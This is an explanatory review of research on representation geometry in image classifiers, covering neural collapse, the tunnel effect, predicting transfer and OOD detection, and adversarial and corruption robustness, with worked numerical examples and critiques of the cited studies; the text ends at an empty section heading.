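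Suppose a two-class network gives each image a score $s$ for the correct class and is trained with the usual logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. If every image scores 5, the average loss is 0.0067. If half score 2 and half score 8, the average score is still 5, but the average loss is 0.064, more than nine times as high. Lowering one image's score from 5 adds more loss than raising another's by the same amount removes, so training favours giving all the images of a class the same score. It continues to do so even after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the loss never reaches zero.

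This argument covers only variation that changes the scores. Representations of dogs may also vary in directions that the readout doesn't use, and this variation doesn't affect the loss. But it depends on the network's weights, and most training recipes include weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss. The unused variation therefore tends to fade too over a long training run.

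Papyan, Han and Donoho described the end point of class compression in 2020 and called it *neural collapse*. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties. The representations of all images in a class converge on the class mean. The class means move as far apart as they can, with equal angles between them, so that three means form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. The readout weights for each class line up with its mean. The network comes to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean.

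Real networks stop short of this. The usual measure of how far they have gone is

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{P}\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance within a class and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means. The symbol $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it is not zero. Suppose ten class means have variance 1 in each of nine directions, and the images of each class have variance 0.1 in those directions. NC1 is then 9 × 0.1/10 = 0.09. Lower values mean stronger collapse.

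NC1 measures within-class variation only along the directions in which the class means differ, and ten classes have at most nine such directions. It excludes variation in any other direction, which may be just what a new task needs. Unlike the participation ratio, NC1 also falls when every class shrinks by the same factor in all directions.

### What a new class needs

Suppose a network trained to tell dogs from cars has a direction in its representation that encodes the length of a dog's coat. This direction is useless for the original task. But if two breeds have average coat lengths of 1 and −1 in this direction, with variance 1 within each breed, a linear probe can tell them apart with 84% accuracy.

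If training has shrunk the direction to a tenth of its size, the probe can in principle compensate fully by making its weight ten times as large. This no longer works if the direction also contains variation that training has not shrunk. For example, if lighting moves the representation along the same direction with a standard deviation of 0.3, the breeds have means of 0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. Accuracy falls to 62%, and no choice of weight in that direction will restore it. Units that cannot go below zero can also erase a difference completely. A probe trained only briefly, or with a penalty on large weights, may miss a direction that a better probe could still use.

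Low variance in a direction is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the representation has lost information. Researchers have to train probes to find out what was lost.

### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) attached a linear probe to every layer of several image classifiers. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, a probe on the seventh layer came within 2% of the network's final accuracy on CIFAR-10. The later layers added almost no accuracy, but they compressed the representation until its numerical rank was about the number of classes. Representations of images in the same class moved closer together through these layers, while the class means moved farther apart. Masarczyk and colleagues call the early layers the *extractor* and the later ones the *tunnel*.

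They then probed the same layers on ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell in later layers, closely following the numerical rank. The layer just before the output, where representations are usually taken from, would therefore be one of the worst choices for the new task.

The tunnel forms early in training. In VGG-19, the rank of the deep layers dropped to near the number of classes within the first 75 steps and stayed there. In plain fully connected networks, the tunnel began at the fourth layer regardless of total depth, so adding layers lengthened only the tunnel. Wider networks also mostly had longer tunnels, but ResNet-34 was an exception.

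Tunnel length depended more on the number of classes than on the number of images. Networks trained on fewer CIFAR-100 classes had longer tunnels, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10 began to drop at an earlier layer. CINIC-10 has the same number of classes as CIFAR-10 and several times as many images, yet VGG-19 had a tunnel of the same length on both.

All of this evidence compares layers within one network. Later layers differ from earlier ones in many ways besides rank, so the fact that rank and accuracy fall together doesn't establish that rank predicts which of two networks transfers better.

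### What strengthens or removes the tunnel

The original experiments used images of 32 × 32 pixels and at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, repeated them on a much larger scale, with 64 networks and 8,604 probes. Most of the networks were trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The main score, the share of accuracy retained, was probe accuracy at the last layer before the output divided by probe accuracy at the best layer, so a score of 100% means the network has no tunnel.

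By this score, 39 of the 64 networks had strong tunnels and retained less than 80% on average. Another 13 had medium tunnels, 8 had weak ones and 4 had none. Every network trained on CIFAR had a tunnel. Several changes made a large difference:

| Change | Retained before | Retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random crops and flips to the training images | 64% | 78% |
| Remove pooling from the first two stages of a VGG network | 65% | 84% |
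| Cut a VGG network from 17 layers to 11 | 69% | 89% |
| Replace ResNet-18 (7 × 7 first filters) with a 17-layer VGG (3 × 3) | 67% | 77% |
| Replace ResNet-34 with an 11-layer VGG, which has fewer parameters | 63% | 87% |

The last two rows compare different architectures, so filter size or parameter count may not fully explain the gain. When Harun and colleagues fitted a model to all the variables together, parameter count played a minor role, although Masarczyk and colleagues had attributed the tunnel mainly to excess capacity. The choice between convolutional networks and vision transformers mattered least.

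Increasing the number of classes helped most. To separate the number of classes from the amount of data, the researchers trained networks on 10,000 images drawn from 10, 50 or 100 classes. The tunnel weakened greatly as the number of classes rose. Adding more images per class while keeping 100 classes had a much smaller effect. This fits the loss argument, since a network has to keep more kinds of variation to separate 100 classes than to separate 10.

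Raising the image resolution from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels also increased the share retained, but only slightly. It had a large effect on a second score, which multiplies the accuracies on old and new classes after subtracting chance. The share retained is a ratio, so it can be high even in a network whose layers all perform poorly.

Of eight widely used networks trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, only the two versions of ResNet-50 had a tunnel, and it was weak in both. Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and can take up the whole network.

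The two studies also differ on what the late layers do. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and tried to recover the first task by training a new classifier. It scored 74% on top of the extractor from the second task, but only 56% with the first task's tunnel in between. Harun and colleagues ran the same test with ResNet-18 on two halves of ImageNet-100. At the higher resolution, the new classifier scored 52% on the extractor alone and 57% with the tunnel included, so the late layers evidently helped in that network.

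### Weakening collapse on purpose

If collapse harms transfer, a training method that prevents it should help. Harun and colleagues (2025) tested this and also examined *OOD detection*, the task of recognizing that an image belongs to none of the known classes. Collapse seems to help detection because tight clusters leave more empty space for unfamiliar images to land in. Across the layers of a 17-layer VGG trained on ImageNet-100, stronger collapse correlated with better detection (0.77) and worse transfer (−0.60).

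The researchers tried to get both by splitting the network. The main part, the encoder, has an extra loss term that pushes representations apart:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\,\min_{i\neq n}\left\|\bar z_n-\bar z_i\right\|$$

Here $\bar z_n$ is the representation of the $n$th image in a batch of $N$, scaled to length 1. The term grows without limit as any image's representation approaches its nearest neighbour, so a class can't shrink to a point. A small projector with fixed weights sits on top of the encoder. Its weights are arranged in the same equal-angle pattern as collapsed class means, which encourages collapse in the projector's output. Users take the encoder's output for new classes and the projector's output for detection.

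| Representation (VGG) | NC1 | Error on new classes | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| Projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |

The figures are averages over eight datasets. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The split works as intended, although even the projector accepts two thirds of the unfamiliar images. However, more collapse does not always improve detection, since the ordinary network is more collapsed than the encoder but detects unfamiliar images less well.

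It is less clear that weaker collapse caused the better transfer. The new method also replaces batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch, with group normalisation, which uses each image alone. When the researchers restored batch normalisation and changed nothing else, NC1 in the encoder was 1.40, still well above the ordinary network's 0.77, but the error on new classes rose to 52.0%, worse than with ordinary training. In a small vision transformer, NC1 rose from 2.5 to 5.8, but the error on new classes stayed at 52.6% or 52.7%. So preventing collapse is not enough by itself, and the normalisation may account for most of the gain in the VGG.

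### Training on a single kind of image

A network may discard more than differences within classes. If all its training images are X-rays, it has no reason to record that they are X-rays. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, turn this into a theorem. They divide an input $x$ into class features $x_y$ and domain features $x_d$, which are independent of each other, and assume that training finds a representation $z$ that minimises

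$$I(x;z)-\beta\, I(z;y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $y$ is the label. The first term penalizes all the information the representation keeps, and the second rewards information that helps predict the label. When every training image comes from the same domain, information about the domain increases the penalty without helping to predict the label. The best representation that still determines the label therefore keeps no information about the domain, so $I(x_d;z)=0$.

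Yang and colleagues looked for the consequences in 11 single-domain datasets, including tissue slides, satellite photographs, leaf diseases and yoga poses. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each and tested whether it could detect images from other domains. The standard detection score is the network's highest class probability. With this score, a network trained on slides of colon tissue accepted 53% of images from other domains as its own, including street numbers and photographs of places. A nearest-neighbour test on the features of DINOv2, a model pretrained on varied images, accepted almost none.

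This is good evidence that narrow training makes a common kind of detector fail, but not that domain information has vanished. On the same fine-tuned networks, another detector measured the distance of an image's representation from the training classes, taking their covariance into account. It accepted 12.5% of the foreign images for colon tissue and 3.8% for kidney tissue, while the common detector accepted 53% and 76.6%. It could not have done this if the representations contained no domain information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure mutual information directly and that a detector can fail to use information that is there.

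Their remedy is to use DINOv2 first to reject images from outside the domain, then pass the rest to the fine-tuned network. The fine-tuned network is still needed because general features are worse for detecting unfamiliar classes within the domain. Averaged over ten of the datasets, the DINOv2 test wrongly accepted 80% of images from such classes, while a test based on the fine-tuned ResNet's highest class probability accepted 62%. All these figures measure how well unfamiliar images are detected, not how well a probe would classify them.

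### Equal accuracy, unequal transfer

Chou and colleagues compared whole networks, which is closer to the choice a user faces. They trained nine convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 from scratch: three sizes each of ResNet and VGG, plus MobileNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet. They trained each architecture with two optimisers, SGD (gradient descent on small batches) with momentum and AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. For each pairing of architecture and optimiser, they trained up to 48 networks, varying the learning rate (four values), weight decay (four levels) and random seed (three). All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and scored between 88% and 95% on the test images.

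The researchers then probed each network on CIFAR-100 or on ImageNet classes, with the ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Networks with nearly identical CIFAR-10 accuracy could differ drastically on the new classes. For each of 16 groups of networks, Chou and colleagues correlated the probe accuracy with 18 markers, all computed from CIFAR-10 alone. Fourteen groups used CIFAR-100 and two used ImageNet classes. The table covers 15 of the markers, with the lowest, median and highest correlation over the 16 groups:

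| Marker on CIFAR-10 test images | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | −0.56 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| Confidence score (AUROC) | −0.79 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Entropy of the predictions | −0.75 | −0.35 | 0.85 |
| Share of active units | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Average covariance between units | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Distance between representations | −0.17 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
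| Angle between representations | −0.82 | −0.08 | 0.60 |
| NC1 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Distance within a class | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Effective dimension (GLUE) | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Effective radius (GLUE) | −0.93 | −0.33 | 0.38 |
| Effective utility (GLUE) | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The other three markers describe how the centres and the internal variation of different classes line up. Alignment between centres had a high median of 0.79, but it fell to 0.14 in one group. The remaining two changed sign from group to group.

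Test accuracy performed remarkably badly. Among the VGG-19 networks trained with SGD, its correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-100 was −0.96, so picking the best CIFAR-10 network would have meant picking nearly the worst one for transfer. In all five groups trained with AdamW the correlation was positive. A user would have to know in advance which case applied. (The narrow range of test accuracies also leaves this marker less to work with than it would have among networks of very different quality.)

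Effective dimension and utility from the GLUE framework were the most dependable markers, with correlations of at least 0.62 in all 16 groups. In every group, networks with higher-dimensional class manifolds transferred better. The ordinary participation ratio, computed within each class, did almost as well in most groups, but its correlations were only 0.24 and 0.20 for VGG-19 and EfficientNet trained with AdamW. Numerical rank was weakest for VGG-19 trained with SGD. NC1 had the wrong sign in three of the AdamW groups, where networks with stronger collapse transferred better. This isn't too surprising, since NC1 ignores variation outside the directions of the class means.

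Markers computed from the training images gave similarly strong correlations. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, an earlier workshop version of the study, had already reported the pattern using training data. A user can therefore check a network for overcompression without setting data aside.

These are the clearest results in favour of high dimension. Their main weakness is that learning rate and weight decay produced nearly all the differences between the networks in a group. Strong weight decay might compress the classes and separately harm transfer, which would produce the same correlation. The corruption test in the same study also shows that the pattern applies only to new classes.

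### Choosing between two sets of ImageNet weights

Chou and colleagues next tried their markers on networks that other people had trained. The machine-learning library PyTorch offers 20 architectures with two sets of ImageNet weights each. The second set always has higher ImageNet accuracy, but it may not transfer better.

The rule was to prefer the version with both higher effective dimension and higher utility if each difference exceeded the combined standard errors of the two estimates, and otherwise to prefer neither. The researchers then trained linear probes on nine other datasets and counted how often the preferred version performed better.

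RegNet-X 1.6GF, a mid-sized convolutional network, is a clear example of this rule. From the first version of its weights to the second, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 79.7% and effective dimension fell from 11.4 to 9.2. Probe accuracy fell from 54.0% to 40.5% on car models and from 40.4% to 23.0% on aircraft models. Choosing the weights by ImageNet accuracy would therefore have selected the worse version for classifying aircraft.

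Overall, the rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. The paper mentions 15 architectures with a verdict, but its table lists only 14, and the total covers those 14 with nine comparisons each. The conference poster by Chou and colleagues includes the missing architecture, a ResNeXt for which the rule was right in five of nine comparisons. Adding it brings the total to 97 of 135, or 72%.

For comparison, Chou and colleagues report that ImageNet accuracy predicted the winner 37.22% of the time. This figure seems to cover all 20 architectures, which give 180 comparisons, since 67 of 180 is 37.22%. On the 126 comparisons in the table, ImageNet accuracy predicted the winner 40 times, or 32%.

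Neither figure is a demanding baseline. The first version had the higher probe accuracy in 85 of the 126 comparisons, so always choosing the older weights would have been right 67% of the time. The geometric rule gets seven more comparisons right, all from one architecture, a Wide ResNet, for which it correctly preferred the second version. The newer training recipes also often include label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence. According to work that Harun and colleagues cite, label smoothing strengthens collapse. One change of recipe could therefore have lowered both dimension and transfer in many pairs, so the 14 pairs are far from independent.

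Sorting the table by dataset tells us more than the total does:

| New dataset | Rule right, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Food | 14 |
| Flowers | 13 |
| Car models | 12 |
| Aircraft models | 11 |
| Plant and animal species | 11 |
| Skin lesions | 11 |
| Textures | 9 |
| Places | 7 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 4 |

The rule did worst on pets, probably because ImageNet already includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so the pet classes are hardly new. Compression that helps separate the old classes should help separate these too. The rule did best on food, flowers and cars, where the new classes depend on finer distinctions than most ImageNet labels require.

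Among the architectures, the two largest vision transformers gave the worst results. The rule was right in four of nine cases for ViT-L/16 and in one of nine for ViT-H/14 (with one tie, counted as an error). For these models, one version used a linear classifier trained on ImageNet on top of a frozen network pretrained on other data, while the other fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet. Fine-tuning lowered the effective dimension of ViT-L/16 from 9.6 to 6.5, the largest fall in the table, yet probe accuracy rose from 58% to 66% on plant and animal species and from 84% to 87% on cars. Lower dimension evidently did not mean overspecialisation in this case, perhaps because fine-tuning added useful features while it compressed the classes.

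Several other markers, including NC1 and the participation ratio, scored between 62% and 76% on the same kind of test, alone or in pairs. Some did slightly better than effective dimension and utility. NC1 performed poorly on CIFAR-10 but not here, which makes it hard to name a best marker.

The choice matters less if the user can retrain the whole network. On flowers and cars, both versions reached similar accuracy after full fine-tuning, although the first version sometimes learned faster at the start.

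### When collapse carries over to new classes

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They use theory and experiments to argue that collapse can extend to new images of the training classes and to classes the network has never seen. They say this is why networks trained on many classes do well at *few-shot learning*, where a new classifier has only a handful of examples per class. A follow-up, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), found a strong correlation between collapse and few-shot accuracy across several datasets and architectures. One dataset had 64 classes for training and 20 others for testing.

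Much of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish the compression of training classes from that of new classes. Chou and colleagues measured the former, but the few-shot argument depends on new classes forming tight clusters of their own, which a few examples would be enough to locate. A network can compress its training classes without forming tight clusters for new ones, particularly if it was trained on only ten classes. With many training classes, features that cluster each of them tightly are more likely to do the same for a new class. The tunnel experiments are consistent with this, since training on more classes weakened the tunnel.

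The amount of data for the probe matters too. Suppose two new classes have means of 1 and −1 along one useful direction, and every direction has variance 1 within each class. The probe estimates both class means from its examples and assigns each image to the nearer one. With $n$ examples per class and $d$ directions in all, its accuracy is roughly

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d/(2n)}}\right)$$

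| Examples per class | 20 directions | 2,000 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72% | 53% |
| 500 | 84% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 82% |

With only five examples, the useless directions nearly obscure the useful one, so a network that has compressed them does far better. They do little harm when there are thousands of examples, and it then matters more that the network has kept the useful direction. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the probes in the CIFAR-10 experiments had a hundred times as much data per class as a five-example test. Compression could therefore help few-shot learning in the same networks where it harms a well-trained probe.

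### High dimension without learning

More dimensions are not always better. Chou and colleagues note that randomly initialised networks have very high-dimensional class manifolds and generalise poorly. These networks retain a great deal of variation, but they mix position, lighting, pose and background together. Two breeds of dog may differ in many small ways without differing much along any single direction in the representation, which is what a linear probe needs to tell them apart. Training has to create such directions before they can be preserved.

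A fall in dimension therefore can't mean the same thing at every stage of training. Early on, it may accompany the learning of useful features, but later it may mean that the network is discarding features its own task no longer needs. Chou and colleagues restrict their claim to networks that have learned the original task about equally well, so their correlations don't cover comparisons between a trained network and a poorly trained one.

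The curvature of a manifold may matter for generalisation as well as its dimension. *Generalizable Representation Geometry for Grating Stimuli in Primary Visual Cortex and Artificial Neural Networks* examines how mouse visual cortex responds to striped patterns at different angles. A decoder trained on a limited range of angles could generalise to angles outside it, and how well it did so correlated with both the curvature and the dimension of the neural manifold. A similar geometry emerged in PredNet, a network that learns without class labels by predicting the next frame of a video.

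## Corrupted images and adversarial attacks

Blurring an image does not change its class, so a network can classify the blurred image with its original readout, without a newly trained probe. When Chou and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C as a control, the link between high-dimensional class manifolds and OOD accuracy did not carry over. Accuracy on clean test images was usually the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted ones, and different types of corruption were associated with different geometric patterns.

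This is roughly what one would expect. A direction that encodes coat length helps a probe separate two breeds, but if the original readout gives that direction no weight, keeping it does not change how a blurred dog is classified. The effect of the blur depends on how far it moves the score compared with the distance to the decision boundary, and the spectrum of the clean representations does not measure how far the score moves. If every clean image scores 2 and a corruption adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 98% of the images stay on the correct side of zero. With a standard deviation of 4, only 69% do.

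### Predicting robustness from neighbour graphs

Hazratian and Zia are more optimistic about geometry as a predictor of robustness, though they measure it with graphs instead of a covariance spectrum. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, saved checkpoints during training, and computed their measures from each checkpoint's representations of clean CIFAR-10 images. They compared the measures with accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and on two re-collected test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. The trained network scored 95.3% on clean images, 88.5% on CIFAR-10.1, 82.2% on CIFAR-10.2, and 76.4% on the strongest corruptions.

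For each class, they scaled the representations to length 1 and linked two images if each was among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer pairs. If $W$ is the matrix of link strengths and $D$ holds each image's total on its diagonal, the normalised Laplacian is

$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\,W\,D^{-1/2}$$

Their main measure is the *log-determinant*, the logarithm of the product of this matrix's non-zero eigenvalues. It tends to be larger when there are many alternative routes through the graph. For four images linked in a chain with equal strength, the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.5, 1.5 and 2, and the log-determinant is 0.41. If all four are linked to each other, the three non-zero eigenvalues are all 4/3, and the log-determinant rises to 0.86.

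The other measure is *Ollivier–Ricci curvature*, which describes how much the neighbourhoods of two linked images overlap. Imagine a pile of sand spread over the neighbours of image $u$, and let $W_1$ be the average distance the sand must travel to end up spread over the neighbours of image $v$. The curvature of the link is

$$\kappa(u,v) = 1-\frac{W_1}{d(u,v)}$$

where $d(u,v)$ is the distance between the two images in the graph. Every link in the chain has a curvature of 0, and every link in the fully connected group has a curvature of 2/3.

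Hazratian and Zia associate robustness with a low log-determinant and a high curvature. In the four-image example, adding links raises both, so it isn't obvious what sort of graph would combine a low log-determinant with a high curvature. There is also some doubt about which matrix the experiments used. The log-determinant of a normalised Laplacian cannot exceed 1 for a connected graph, however many images it has, but a table of results for different values of $k$ lists log-determinants of 499 and 1,002.

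The correlations are high. The last column below shows the number of checkpoints at which the standard formula would give the paper's reported p-value for each rank correlation.

| Measure | Spearman correlation with OOD accuracy | Implied number of checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −0.88 | about 45 |
| Curvature | +0.68 | about 20 |
| Heat trace (another summary of the Laplacian) | +0.84 | about 21 |
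| Lifetime of separate clusters | −0.70 | about 22 |
| Anisotropy | +0.93 | about 33 |
| Feature norm (length of the representation) | −0.91 | about 39 |
| CKA (a similarity score for representations) | +0.11 | about 130 |

The paper does not give the number of checkpoints, and no single number is consistent with the correlations and p-values in all the rows. The p-values for a further test, on corrupted images from Tiny ImageNet, agree with each other and imply 20 checkpoints. With that many, a correlation of −0.88 would have a p-value of about 3 in 10 million, so it would still be statistically significant despite the inconsistency. But the p-value formula assumes independent observations, and successive checkpoints of one training run are far from independent.

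### Quantities that drift during training

Suppose that OOD accuracy rises at every checkpoint. The epoch number then has a rank correlation of exactly 1 with accuracy, and so does the electricity used so far. Any property of the network that rises or falls steadily during training will do almost as well, whether or not it has anything to do with robustness. The table looks very much like this. Feature norm and anisotropy, two simple statistics that Hazratian and Zia included as baselines, both beat the graph measures. (Anisotropy usually means that a few directions hold most of the variance, so its +0.93 could also pass for strong evidence in favour of low dimension.)

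The comparison includes neither the epoch number nor ID accuracy. For the CIFAR tests, choosing a checkpoint by log-determinant gave epoch 199, which was the best, at 89.75%. It was also the last, so finishing the training run would have given the same result. Choosing by curvature gave epoch 60, at 71.25%, and combining the two gave epoch 160, at 86.25%.

On the Tiny ImageNet corruptions, the log-determinant rule selected epoch 20. This is odd, because the rule uses only CIFAR-10 images and the paper describes the checkpoints as the same, so the choice should not depend on the test. The choice also made little difference, since the selected checkpoints were all within 0.6 points of the best one's 33.0%.

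Hazratian and Zia ran controls in which they shuffled the labels or the features, or rewired the graph while keeping each image's number of links, and the correlations collapsed or changed sign. These controls show that the measures depend on real neighbourhood structure, but they don't separate robustness from training time, because training builds up the same structure that shuffling destroys. The correlations also grew stronger as the corruptions became more severe. Training time alone doesn't obviously explain that, although accuracy under mild corruption may level off sooner. A better test would control for ID accuracy, and the results of Chou and colleagues suggest that little of the correlation would remain.

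### Why small changes can do so much damage

An adversarial attack adds up many effects that are each too small to matter. Take a linear score over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image, $s=\sum_i w_i x_i$, and let the attacker change each value by at most $\varepsilon$. The worst change moves every pixel against its weight, which lowers the score by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

If noise moves each pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives:

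| Weights | Typical effect of random noise | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 weights of 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.96 |
| 10 weights of 0.175 | 0.017 | 0.055 |

The attack does almost 18 times as much damage to the classifier that relies a little on every feature as it does to the other. Noise affects both classifiers equally, so testing with noise would not reveal this difference.

An attacker can also use a direction along which natural images barely vary. Suppose the signal $x_1$ is 1 or −1, a second direction $x_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the score is $x_1 + 50x_2$. On natural images, the second term has a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 98% are still classified correctly. But moving an image by 0.02 along the second direction can lower its score from 1 to 0. If the score were $x_1$ alone, the attacker would have to move the image by 1. The participation ratio of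 the inputs is 1.0002, so it does not reveal this weakness.

Linear examples can't fully explain adversarial vulnerability. In real networks, attacks that recompute the gradient after each small step work better than attacks that take one large step. If the score were linear, recomputing the gradient would make no difference because it would never change.

Defences are hard to compare because the result also depends on how the limit is defined. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits, most of them with *adversarial training* (training on attacked images). They measured how far an attack moved each image's representation, relative to the typical distance between clean images. The defence that lost the least accuracy to its own attack had the least stable representations,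 which they present as a disagreement between accuracy and geometry.

Much of the disagreement comes from unequal attacks. One attack moved every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, while another, with the same nominal $\varepsilon$, moved only the most sensitive pixel that far. An undefended network lost 23 points of accuracy to the former and 5.5 to the latter. When all the networks faced the stronger attack at its highest setting, accuracy and geometry gave the same ranking:

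| Training | Accuracy lost | Movement of representations |
|---|---|---|
| On the stronger attack | 33 points | 0.206 |
| On the weaker attack | 72 points | 0.300 |
| No defence | 86 points | 0.414 |

### Images that a network confidently assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measure dimension in the space of input images instead of representations. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, they define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. Most of these images look nothing like members of the class. To sample the set for "cat", they start with random noise and gradually adjust the pixels until the probability of "cat" passes 0.9. They repeat this many times and compute the participation ratio of the resulting images. They also estimate intrinsic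 dimension from nearest neighbours, which gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

| Images of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Perceptual manifold, standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Perceptual manifold, most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The standard network classifies 95% of clean images correctly and none under attack. Across 18 networks, dimension fell as accuracy under attack rose, even though none of the networks had been trained to reduce dimension. In one network with 71% accuracy under attack, some of the images generated for deer, dogs and horses were recognisable as animals, and those classes had unusually low participation ratios of 80 to 140. Almost everywhere else, the generated images looked like noise.

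The pattern also appears in larger images. For a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the perceptual manifolds had participation ratios above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. For CLIP, the manifolds were defined by high similarity between image and text instead of high class probability. Their dimension was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

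Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension explains why attacks succeed. A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image, so an attacker does not have far to go. Their toy model places a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at random in a cube with $D$ dimensions and sides of length 1. Two random points in the cube differ by an average squared distance of $1/6$ per dimension. If the ellipsoid is long enough, moving along it removes the difference in $d$ of those dimensions, leaving

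$$\frac{D-d}{6}$$

With $D = 3{,}072$, this squared distance is 510 for a 10-dimensional set and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. A real ellipsoid has limited length, which adds a second term. In the researchers' simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

The numbers don't quite support the explanation, though. An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only about 3, so even the largest ellipsoid in the simulation would be beyond its reach. The toy model also predicts a squared distance of about 470 for a 250-dimensional set, hardly less than for a 10-dimensional one. If that were right, the most robust networks would already be about as safe as possible, but they still fail on more than a quarter of attacked images. In real networks, the measured distances shrink almost to zero as dimension rises, which the toy model doesn't account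 for.

The sampling method may account for part of it. For a standard network, a slight change to the noise passes the threshold, so the final images are almost the same as the starting ones. Uniform noise varies equally in every pixel, which gives a participation ratio of 3,072 with enough samples. The reported eigenvalues for standard networks cluster around 0.1, close to the 1/12 that uniform noise would have. A ratio of 3,060 therefore largely reflects the fact that small changes fool the network, which makes it less convincing as a separate cause.

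The 0.9 threshold also complicates the comparison, because standard networks often give correctly classified test images a probability of 95% or more, while robust ones typically give them 60% to 70%. The threshold is therefore much stricter for robust networks and probably excludes most real photographs of the class. Lower confidence could explain some of the fall in dimension, and a threshold set relative to each network's usual confidence would be a fairer test.

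### High dimension and resistance to noise

An earlier paper involving two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), seems to show the opposite. It reports that networks whose class regions have a higher dimension lose less accuracy to random noise and to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. These regions are also sets of input images that a network confidently assigns to a class, usually with a cut-off of 50%.

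Fort and colleagues estimated the effective dimension of the region of images that a network assigns to a given class. They took random flat slices through the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR images, each passing through a training image from another class, and searched each slice for an image that the network would assign to the target class. Two flat sets generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least that of the space, which is why a random line in three-dimensional space usually hits a plane but misses another line. So if a slice needs 50 dimensions to contain such an image, the region's effective dimension is about 3,022. In a well-trained ResNet, all ten classes had effective dimensions above 3,000.

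Class regions are curved and finite, so the number also depends on their size. Random slices hit a large region close to the starting image more often than a small, distant one, because the large region covers more directions from that image. But the search has no distance limit, so the image it finds may be much too far away to serve as an attack.

The two findings are fairly easy to reconcile. Fort and colleagues looked at noise and common corruptions, while Salvatore and colleagues looked at attacks, and the linear example shows that a network can resist one without resisting the other. The dimensions also cover different ranges. Well-trained standard networks are near the top of the scale in both studies, and a rise from 3,000 to 3,040 among them could accompany better training. The much lower dimension of 250 resulted from methods designed to resist attacks.

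The two results are still in some tension. Fort and colleagues tested Gaussian noise partly because earlier work had found that robustness to it also predicts adversarial robustness. If that held across both sets of networks, the two correlations with dimension should have the same sign. Applying both measures to the same networks would test this directly.

It is also unclear whether dimension helps predict robustness to noise once accuracy is known. Larger training sets, data augmentation and wider layers all raised the dimension, but they are also standard ways to improve a network in general. Networks trained on random labels had lower-dimensional regions. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, are an exception, since adding networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. The noise result covers many models and training settings but only two of the ten classes,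 because the search requires a lot of computation.

### Early layers and the $1/n$ spectrum

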